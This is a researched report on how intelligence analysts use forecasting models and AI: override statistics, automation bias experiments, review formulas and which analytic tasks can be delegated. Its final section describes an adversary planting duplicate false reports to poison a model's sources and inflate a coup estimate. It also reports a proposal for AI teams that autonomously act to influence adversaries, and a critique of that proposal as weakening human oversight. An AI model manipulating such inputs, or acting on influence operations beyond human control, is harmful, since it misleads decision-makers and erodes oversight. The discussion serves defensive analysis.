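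People who can override a model make too many exceptions. When psychologists showed clinicians a formula's answer and let them depart from it, the clinicians generally did better than they had without the formula, but worse than if they had simply accepted its answer.

An expert who knows things a formula doesn't can still make its forecasts less accurate by overriding it too often. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts. It is right in 80% of ordinary cases but always wrong in 20 "broken leg" cases, where it leaves out a decisive fact. An expert spots all 20 but also reverses 80 ordinary forecasts. This corrects 20 errors through knowledge and 16 by luck, but spoils 64 correct forecasts, for a net loss of 28. If the expert reversed only 30 ordinary forecasts, there would be a net gain of 2. With a formula this accurate, almost four in ten overrides must be broken-leg cases before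 overriding improves accuracy.

Meehl's "broken legs", decisive facts that a model leaves out, are probably more common in politics than in parole, because generals defect and presidents die, and a simulation's list of actors is fixed before it runs. Meehl's evidence also concerns formulas that researchers had fitted to many past cases with known outcomes. The statistical models in ICEWS fit that description fairly well, but a simulation of the secession of Punjab does not, because nobody can check it against past secessions. An analyst therefore has much better grounds for overriding the simulation than the statistical models.

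If the model has an input for the new fact, such as the army's position, changing that input and running the model again is better than adjusting the result by hand. If it has no such input, the analyst should record the original forecast, the adjusted one and the reason for the change. After a hundred overrides, the agency could score both sets of forecasts to find out whether its analysts override the model too often.

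### People working with language models

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a small trial of the same arrangement with language models. In the main study, 78 students and other adults in Berkeley worked in teams of three but each entered their own forecasts. The questions came from a pool of 30 on Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. Ming excluded one person with an impossible score. Of the remaining 77, 35 had no AI and 42 could consult one of four language models.

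| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who argued the question through with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| The market | – | 0.035 |

Taken together, the 42 people with AI scored about 0.136, hardly better than the people without it and much worse than the models alone. An agency that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the models' forecasts alone.

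The small group that argued with the model did better than any of the four models, and almost as well as the market. By Ming's account, these people explored what might intervene or what the market might be missing, and left the data to the model. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see another person's point of view. The people who used the model to check a guess they had already made did worse than someone who says 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Ming thinks they used the model to support their reasoning instead of challenging it.

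That last result is uncomfortable for intelligence agencies, because many toolmakers recommend checking a draft judgement against a model. But it is based on only nine people, who could have come from as few as three teams. Ming sorted the participants into styles after watching how they worked, so the styles may reflect differences in ability that the participants already had. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

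An analyst who writes down a forecast before seeing the model's keeps the two independent, as a pooling rule requires. Ming's trial doesn't show that analysts should avoid forming a view first, because its participants wrote their own final forecasts and were free to ignore the model when it disagreed with them.

### Splitting the question

An expert and a model can also answer different parts of a question. RAND gives the example of a client deciding how to position NATO forces in Poland. The client needs the probability that Russia will invade a Baltic state by 2027, which depends on smaller questions, such as how long Russia would take to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends.

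Suppose that a statistical model gives a 30% chance that the forces will be ready in time. A specialist on the Kremlin puts the chance of an invasion at 10% if they are ready and 1% if they are not. (All three figures are invented.) The combined forecast is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

Each part of the forecast comes from the source better suited to estimate it, and a reader who disagrees can see which number to dispute. But one poor estimate can make the combined forecast inaccurate. If the specialist's 10% should have been 30%, the total rises to 9.7%, while raising the model's 30% to 50% only brings it to 5.5%.

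Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper by RAND and Metaculus, sets out a full procedure based on this idea. Subject matter experts first write scenarios and identify what drives each one. They turn the early signs of each scenario into narrow questions that will have clear answers, choosing those whose answers would be most useful to the client. Forecasters then give probabilities, which the team uses to revise the scenarios. If an answer is surprising, the team re-examines its assumptions. The scenarios raise possibilities that forecasters might not have thought to ask about, and the team can use the forecasts to judge which scenarios deserve attention.

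Games could supply questions in the same way. If the player who leads country X unexpectedly closes a port, forecasters can estimate how likely the real X is to do so, which a single game cannot show. Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026) lists a paper on combining the two methods to improve strategic assessment in American defence organisations. The idea is old. Brewer's *Gaming* (1974), a RAND paper on games as a forecasting method, listed the validation of games as a subject that needed research.

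In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, also written for RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) want forecasting methods to "complement and enhance, not replace" the techniques analysts already use. Agencies will find that easy to accept, but it doesn't settle how much weight the forecast should get when it contradicts the analyst. If the analyst in country Y still says 20% after seeing the model's 60%, someone must already have decided whether to give the reader the analyst's 20%, the average of 40%, or both estimates.

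## When do people rely too much, or too little, on a model?

The makers of predictive simulations usually promise that an analyst will make the final judgement. That protects the reader of a forecast only if the analyst can tell good output from bad. People get this wrong both by accepting wrong advice (automation bias) and by rejecting advice that is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion).

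### Why people follow bad advice and ignore good advice

An analyst who acts on wrong advice from a model makes an error of commission. For example, the analyst might repeat a model's 60% chance of a coup in country Y when cables on the desk show that the generals have just made peace with the president. An analyst who fails to act because the model gave no warning makes an error of omission. For example, the analyst might see a 2% chance of a coup and never open the cables about a mutiny. Omissions are harder to study because nobody records which files an analyst didn't open. They may also be the greater danger with simulations, since a model can't give warning of a faction that nobody included in it.

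*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains automation bias as a form of offloading. People hand part of their thinking to the machine, then pay less attention to both the machine and the task. They use its output as a shortcut instead of looking for information. They come to credit the machine with decision-making powers its designers never gave it, and in severe cases they prefer its recommendation to contradictory evidence.

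People make more of these errors when a model performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more of them with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Checking an accurate model less often is partly sensible, because each error takes longer to find. If a forecast takes an hour to check and the model is wrong one time in five, a reviewer finds an error for every five hours of work. If the model is wrong one time in fifty, finding an error takes 50 hours. A reviewer who checks 49 correct forecasts before reaching a wrong one also learns to expect that checking will find nothing.

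One source of algorithm aversion is having seen an algorithm make a mistake. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people's trust fell sharply after they saw an algorithm err, although they tended to favour its advice if they had seen no errors.

People also favour their own opinions. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) offered people a bonus for accurately estimating a US state's rank by number of airline passengers, and let them choose whose estimate would count. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is therefore a preference for one's own judgement.

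People have died because operators relied too little on automated systems, and because they relied too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. The opposite happened in 2003, when the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An order to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely.

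### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its tail, wing tips and wing taper with a guide. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and saw only part of the aircraft.

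After giving a first answer, the participant received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A description said the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. These three variations produced eight conditions. In a ninth, the participant got no advice and no chance to change the answer.

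People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The description of the adviser made little difference, and mentioning "extensive testing" raised the rate by less than two percentage points. Knowledge of AI mattered more. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that after advice from the algorithm, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most background. They suggest that complete beginners are wary of AI, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it, and more knowledge corrects that overconfidence.

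Switching isn't always a mistake, since someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The curve doesn't separate these people from those the advice misled.

The later experiment does try to separate them. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They looked for errors only in the easier rounds with advice from the AI, where participants could check the answer against the guide.

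| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, according to the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows should match, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why they differ. The figures in the text are about half those in the tables. The figures in the text may include only some switches, perhaps those towards wrong advice, as a share of all rounds, but this is a guess. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their minds much less often than the public did.

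The third row understates how easily people were misled. Its percentages are based on 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, which matches the number of easier rounds with any AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

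The last row has a worse problem, because it probably overstates algorithm aversion. The advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as algorithm aversion. If the cadets really rejected the advice in all 229, their first answers must have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of the 258 rounds. Yet in practice they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. More likely, only a switch to the recommended answer counted as following the advice. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI recommended the same one would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias and that the cadets were as averse as the public, but the figures don't show either.

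The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference remains after statistical adjustment for practice results. However, the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common, and they were volunteers from a single course. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

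They also praise the cadets for switching nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%). The cadets' extra trust was misplaced in the experiment, because the advice was equally likely to be right under either description, though it would be good judgement in an army where testing predicts accuracy. An analyst who relies on a contractor's claim that a model is "extensively validated" could be misled in the same way.

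### From aircraft to forecasts

The aircraft experiments show that some people will follow a machine even when the right answer is in front of them. Analysts have a harder task, because no guide shows whether Y's government will fall. But they have days instead of seconds, colleagues who will challenge them, and the option of moving only part of the way towards the model's forecast. A single outcome can rarely show that a forecast was wrong. If a model gives a 60% chance that the government will fall and it survives, an analyst who accepted that figure may still have been right to do so. The experiments therefore cannot show how often an analyst would notice that a forecast of 60% should have been 35%.

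Evidence from forecasting points more towards people using models too little. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied people on SAGE, the platform that combined a crowd's forecasts with a model's. They treated each person's forecast as a weighted average of the person's own belief, *x*, and the machine's forecast, *m*:

*y* = *αx* + (1 − *α*)*m*

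Since nobody had recorded their beliefs beforehand, the researchers estimated *x* from a control group that did not see the machine's forecasts. The average *α* was 0.86, so the machine's forecast had a weight of 14%. At that weight, an analyst in country Y who estimated a probability of 20% and then saw the model's forecast of 60% would move to about 26%.

Whether an average of 14% is too little depends on how good the model is. It is more worrying that only the best forecasters relied on the models when the models could be expected to do well, and that people tended to choose models that agreed with what they already believed, which mostly makes people more confident.

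National security professionals may be particularly reluctant to take a model's advice. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 70 of them and 301 online workers made estimates, received advice and then revised their answers. The professionals relied less on advice from an algorithm than the online workers did, and their accuracy suffered. But the experiment had only four questions, and on one of them, about sanctions for a cyber attack, the advice gave a probability of just 12% for an event that then happened. With four different questions, relying less on the advice could have improved accuracy.

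Overconfidence may explain why some people rely too little on a model. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on surveys of about 2,000 national security officials. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. Someone that sure of a view has little reason to defer to a model. But these were quick survey answers, and the Canadian intelligence analysts' written forecasts were too cautious. The danger may be greatest when an analyst decides alone whether to accept a model's estimate.

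Asking analysts whether they trust models would reveal little about how they use those models. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people forecasting world events preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found in three online experiments that people relied more on algorithms, relative to the opinions of others, as a task got harder. This is a concern in political forecasting because models answer some of the hardest questions badly, such as where a new war will start.

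### When does review help?

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 85 right. The agency then pays reviewers to check all 100. They correct half of the 15 errors, a gain of 7.5, but also change a tenth of the 85 correct answers to wrong ones, a loss of 8.5. Accuracy falls to 84%.

In general, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and *s* the share of its correct answers that they spoil. Accuracy after review is

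*a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *as*

and review helps only if *f*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). The table keeps the same reviewers, who fix half of the errors and spoil a tenth of the correct answers, and gives them better and better models.

| Model alone | After review | *f*/*s* needed for review to help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 80% | 3 |
| 85% | 84% | 5.7 |
| 95% | 88% | 19 |

These reviewers improve the forecasts of any model that is less than 83% accurate and worsen those of any model that is more accurate. A review procedure that worked well with a weak model can therefore reduce accuracy after an upgrade. The office may be slow to notice, because people remember when an analyst caught the model's mistake, while a correct forecast that someone changed for the worse looks like an ordinary miss.

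Automation bias lowers *f* in this sum. A reviewer who approves every forecast corrects no errors and adds none, so the forecasts are exactly as good as the model's and the review doesn't provide the promised safeguard. Algorithm aversion raises *s*, which can make the forecasts worse than they would be with no reviewer.

The harm done by each kind of error matters as well as accuracy. If missing a coup does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer who catches coups the model missed may be worth having even if total accuracy drops. When the model gives probabilities, a reviewer helps by moving the forecast closer to the true chance. Changing the model's 60% to 40% improves the expected Brier score if the true chance is below 50% and worsens it if the true chance is above that.

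In the extreme case, a human reviewer does best not to intervene. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that having a person oversee a machine creates a false sense of security. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to watch closely but keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy launches aircraft often and learns within seconds whether a launch has gone well, while no intelligence agency has a comparable record for predicting coups.

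### Can a team beat its better member?

Researchers who study people working with AI often report that people did better with the AI than without it. An agency should also ask whether people using the AI did better than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people alone or AI alone did better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, and 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

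The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Their examples come from one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the share of cases in which the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were independent.

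| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

With the birds, people nearly always chose the right answer when either they or the AI had it. With the hotel reviews, they did worse than the AI, despite having plenty of room to improve on it. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds its theory on how strongly the person's and the machine's errors are correlated and how well someone's confidence reflects whether they are right.

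A larger and newer analysis found the same pattern with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People and AI together again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the two collections hardly overlap, so their agreement is reassuring.

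Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This result is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. But it makes sense, because people who do a separate part of the task instead of reviewing the AI's answers have fewer chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Teams of people and models can outperform models alone, even when a person makes the final decision. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested a chain in which a conventional optimisation program passed its recommendation to a language model, which advised a person, who made the final decision about stock. The team scored 0.534, about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the person with the program and the language model with the program.

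Most of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers researchers could check at once. Applied to forecasting, it suggests that analysts should review a model's forecasts on questions where they predict better than the model, such as those about a small country's army, and otherwise leave the forecasts alone. An agency that has never scored its analysts' predictions does not know on which questions they do better than the model.

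### Fluent text

A language model gives reasons for its assessment, whereas a simulation may give only a number, such as 60%, which an analyst can reject without refuting an argument. In a research note published in the CIA's journal in June 2026, a professor at the National Intelligence University argued that generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Their coherent explanations and confident language resemble human reasoning closely enough to create an illusion of understanding. The models also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which an analyst with a heavy workload may accept uncritically.

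The note's most useful point is that a language model influences how an analyst frames a problem and which options they consider, before there is any conclusion to review. This can lead to errors of omission. If the model offers three explanations for troop movements, the analyst may compare them carefully and never think of a fourth. A supervisor may not notice the omission either, because the comparison in the draft looks thorough.

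The note is an argument and reports no experiment. Results on explanations are mixed. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Neither result settles the worry about explanations, because a persuasive one could make people accept both more right answers and more wrong ones.

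### "That is a small difference"

Leaders can also ignore a forecast because they have no use for probabilities, whoever produced them. In early 1975 Henry Kissinger was trying to broker an agreement between Israel and Egypt, and the CIA was warning that failure would have dire consequences. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted his own analysis. Zvi Lanir, who ran a new research centre in the ministry, designed one with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes their work.

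Lanir and Kahneman listed 22 events that might keep a leader awake at night, including all-out war with Syria, a change of regime in Jordan and the loss of oil supplies from Iran. In interviews of about three hours, 19 analysts, academics and ministry staff estimated the chance of each event before the end of the year, first if the talks succeeded and then if they failed in each of four ways. Lanir and Kahneman compared the result to the dials in a cockpit, which let a pilot see at once what has changed. The report was less than 2,000 words.

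Both of its senior readers were generally indifferent to the numbers. The ministry's director-general, told that failure would raise the chance of war with Syria by 10%, said, "That is a small difference." The minister called the probabilities "interesting", but he valued the few judgements that surprised him, because they made him think harder. Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis as a result.

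No algorithm was involved, so this was not algorithm aversion, though a toolmaker whose model was received the same way might have called it that. The same problem has appeared in the United States, where Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about why the intelligence community had not adopted crowd forecasting. One of the three main barriers was decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates. The others were bureaucratic politics and ignorance of how accurate the platforms were.

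The minister turned out to have been right to take the numbers lightly. When Lanir and Kahneman went back to the report 30 years later, they saw that the experts had answered the easier question of whether failed talks would directly bring down the king. The experts had said that failure of the talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of a change of regime in Jordan. These claims were inconsistent, because a war would have shaken every government in the region. Suppose, using invented figures, that the regime had a 30% chance of falling in a war and a 5% chance otherwise. If failure of the talks raised the chance of war from 10% to 20%, the chance of the regime falling would rise from 7.5% to 10%.

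A simulation follows such chains automatically, which is a good reason to use one. But its users, like the director-general, may have little interest in the difference between 7.5% and 10%. A toolmaker who wants leaders' attention might do better to point out that Jordan is on the list than to stress the exact percentage.

### Testing the remedies

The most common advice is to have analysts write down their own forecast before they see the model's. This keeps the two forecasts independent, which matters if the agency means to average them. It is a weaker remedy for automation bias. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and the public still followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time. No group saw the advice first, so nobody knows how much worse that would have been. Writing a number down might also make people more attached to it, which would increase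 aversion to the model. The clearest benefit is that the agency can measure how much analysts rely on the model. If the file shows that an analyst said 20%, saw 60% and moved to 26%, the agency can work out that the analyst gave the model a weight of 15%, and later whether a higher weight would have been better.

People who see an algorithm's mistakes may abandon it even when their own are worse, so the model's error record should be shown next to the analyst's record on similar questions. Both should be broken down by type of question, because easy cases, such as wars that are already under way, can dominate an overall figure. A real record is also better than a description of testing. In the aircraft experiments, people were told how much testing an adviser had gone through, and the cadets paid attention to this but gained nothing from it.

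The evidence for training comes mainly from the cadets, who were not randomly assigned to West Point. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a middling background in AI switched more readily than people with almost none, so a half-day course could conceivably bring a wary analyst to the level of knowledge at which people are most credulous. But their survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. An agency could measure the effect of a course by training half of its analysts first and then testing them all.

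Software can also make analysts reconsider the model's answer, for example by asking them for a reason against it before they accept it. Biswas cites evidence that such prompts change behaviour, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review that favours designs that make people verify the output independently. But a prompt that merely makes people more doubtful will raise *s* as well as *f*. In the example of the 85% model, if reviewers fixed 60% of the errors instead of 50% but spoiled 12% of the correct answers instead of 10%, accuracy would fall from 84% to 83.8%.

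Prompts should do better if they appear only where the model is weak. Suppose the model is right in 60% of the most difficult fifth of cases and in about 91% of the rest, which again makes 85% overall. If the original reviewers look only at the difficult fifth, then of 100 cases they fix 4 of the model's 8 errors there and spoil 1.2 of its 12 correct answers. Accuracy rises to 87.8%, and the reviewers do a fifth of the work. This requires the agency to identify the difficult cases in advance. A large gap between the model's forecast and the analyst's earlier one might help identify them, though SAGE's designers looked for features that would show when to trust the model and found no clear ones.

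All these remedies treat the analyst as working alone. Biswas used an agent-based model to study how colleagues affect one another. Each of 400 simulated workers could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it, and they learned the truth about the AI only by checking. When workers could learn from one another's experience, their opinions became more alike, but they did not rely on the AI more. When they could also see colleagues accepting answers unchecked, and this came to seem normal, the measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.3 to 0.5. The effect reversed when they could see colleagues checking as well. Like any such model, this one shows what its rules can produce, not what happens in an office. An agency could easily try the idea, however, by recording on each draft who had checked the model's output and how.

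To learn whether any of this works, an agency would have to measure *f* and *s*. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave some forecasters a language-model assistant built to give good advice, and others one built to be overconfident and to ignore base rates. An agency could similarly plant flawed forecasts among the real ones, count how many its reviewers catch, and remove any they miss before publication. It would need to plant many, because a reviewer who catches 5 out of 10 could have a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%.

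## Which parts of an analyst's work can be handed to a model, and who answers for the result?

American intelligence agencies already circulate some products that software made on its own, though officials say people will keep making the important decisions. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said AI "coworkers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

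Accounts of the report differ. In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis says only that AI generated it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying a Politico article, calls it "fully autonomous". None of the three gives the report's subject or mentions whether anyone read it before it went out. A digest of foreign newspapers and a forecast of a coup could both count as an intelligence report, so outsiders can learn little from the announcement about which tasks the CIA is willing to hand over.

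The CIA may not have been the first agency to do this. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, said the agency was sending out products "not touched by human hands". According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, a label tells readers whether a machine extracted the information from the image or only distributed the result. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He also said a person may still need to double-check the model in targeting, navigation and warning. That exception covers much of what predictive simulations do, since most are built for warning.

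Officials now rule out replacing analysts less firmly than they once did. Fortune (2024) reported in May of that year that officials insisted generative AI would never replace human analysts. Ellis now promises that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment. Drafting a conclusion seems to require some of the thinking. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, says the agency must not wait for "a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

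Less is public about other countries. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, and its signals agency, GCHQ, commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how to present AI-derived intelligence to decision-makers. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) concludes that British agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and that the government exempts them from many rules. Privacy International campaigns against surveillance and had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements. Its findings mostly concern data collection and processing, so they do not show whether Britain has issued a machine-written assessment. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, suggested that the two countries try out AI on specific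 analytic problems in a shared classified cloud.

### Reading and drafting

Reading is the easiest task to hand over, because analysts receive far more material than they can get through. The CIA's tool for public and commercial data writes annotated summaries and lets analysts ask follow-up questions. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* gives another example, video surveillance footage, which people used to have to review by hand.

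The risk is that the software leaves out something important. In the National Academies' story of country Y, a good summary of the reporting on the election would probably omit the arms smuggling through B, even though the smuggling might help explain the president's hostility to B. An agency can have someone read a random sample of the discarded reports, but the sample has to be large. If one discarded report in 100 matters, a person who reads 50 has about a 40% chance of finding one that does, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance.

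Ellis emphasises drafting. The CIA's AI coworkers will edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and software should be good at some of this. It can spot a sentence that mixes a confidence level with a degree of likelihood, or a draft that fails to explain, as ODNI requires, why its conclusion differs from last month's. It will be worse at detecting that a draft states three harmless assumptions and omits the doubtful one.

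Software could also write a separate version for every reader. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence team, proposes recording analysts' judgements as structured data from which software composes whatever each customer needs. A Nordic manufacturer that depends on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would read something different from a Latin American farming company. Doing this by hand for hundreds of customers would be impractical. In a government, however, two ministers might arrive at the same meeting with different impressions of the same danger. Under ODNI's standards, customers should receive the message the analyst intended, but analysts can't vouch for that if they haven't seen the wording.

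### Questions, sources and explanations

Models can help analysts think of questions. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said their agencies used AI for tasks from summarising to "ideation". A model could suggest 50 questions that cut across several accounts, and the exercise would be worthwhile even if only one was good.

Letting the model choose the question is much riskier. Pfaff worries that generative AI will drive analysts towards the most common interpretations, and recommends using several models alongside human judgement. That should help, although models trained on much of the same text may overlook the same things. An agency would also struggle to find out that its model chose badly, because it can eventually score forecasts against events but has no such test for questions that were never asked.

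A model can compare an informant's latest report with everything the informant has said in ten years, and it may catch a contradiction that a busy analyst would miss. But the officer who meets the informant may be the only one who knows how they get their information and what they want in return. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, also tells officers to watch for fabricators who use AI to invent intelligence. A fabricator could use a model to remove contradictions before the agency's model looked for them. The division of labour that practitioners describe in The Cipher Brief seems sensible here. Their software sorts and flags incoming material, and the analyst accepts its assessment, challenges it or adds context.

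ODNI wants analysts to consider plausible alternatives, and a model can write five accounts of why Y's president has turned on B before an analyst has finished one. Choosing between those accounts is harder to hand over. Nobody can score most explanations, so a model cannot build up a record of correct ones that would justify trusting it with the choice.

### Forecasts

The evidence for replacement is strongest in forecasting, because the best AI systems now match the best people on public questions that resolve within a few months. Even in forecasting, few writers openly argue for replacement. The 2020 CSIS brief came close to doing so for long-range political and economic forecasts, but the evidence since then supports handing over short-range questions instead.

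Stebbins and colleagues take the more usual position. They describe analysts as forming judgements, preparing forecasts and generating insights, and treat forecasting as a supporting discipline that would fit into methods agencies already use. These include scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which colleagues look at a problem from an adversary's side. This is good advice for getting forecasting adopted, and it keeps the forecast tied to an explanation. But it does not show that an analyst should estimate the probability of each scenario, because an agency could follow the whole scheme with a model making those estimates and analysts doing everything else.

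Whether an agency should use a model's forecast in place of an analyst's judgement depends on the question. The case for doing so is strong when forecasting a country's exchange rate next month, but much weaker when predicting whether a particular general will stay loyal, because the analyst may have a classified file that the model wasn't given.

### Analysis or influence?

Analysts are supposed to leave the choice of policy to someone else, and it would be strange to give a model more freedom than they have. One proposal nevertheless moves towards doing so. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) argue in *Emergent Intelligence* that the traditional cycle of collecting information, then analysing it, then sending it out is too slow, and that teams of people and AI should do all three at once. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the other two work on AI and digital strategy at the agency.

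Their plan has three phases. AI first automates repetitive work while officers check its output. It then becomes a collaborator that draws on many kinds of data, with officers guiding its hypotheses. In the last phase, it monitors world events and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". People keep ethical oversight and make the final decisions. But the teams would act quickly within their missions without referring decisions upwards, so the people making the final decisions may be the team's own members.

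In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) objects that this blurs the line between analysis and advocacy. He cites Directive 203, which forbids analysts from shaping assessments to advocate a policy, and calls the danger "mission creep". He does not object to using AI to test assumptions or clarify uncertainty.

The directive only partly supports him. The CIA has always run operations to influence other countries, and carrying out a policy the president has chosen is different from lobbying for it. But his worry is reasonable even without the directive. A team that has designed an intervention in Y will also report on whether it is working, and will want to find that it is. Agencies can reduce this conflict of interest by having someone else do the reporting, but Grunspan and colleagues would combine the two jobs. Because they describe the system as learning from constant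 feedback, a mistaken report of success could also shape the next intervention.

### Deceiving the model

An adversary who knows which sources a model uses can plant false reports in them. Suppose the chance of a coup in country Y is 10%, and a genuine report of discontent in the army should multiply the odds by 1.5. Country X plants a false report of this kind in five small news outlets. If the model treats the five articles as independent, it will multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and arrive at 46%. The estimate would be 14% if the model counted the articles as a single report, and would stay at 10% if it excluded them as planted.

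False sources deceive human analysts too. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American analysts relied on an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his account of mobile weapons laboratories. Software might be better than people at tracing several articles to one origin, because it can compare the wording of thousands of texts. Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe possible deception in their sources, and they could apply the same rule to the texts a model has processed.

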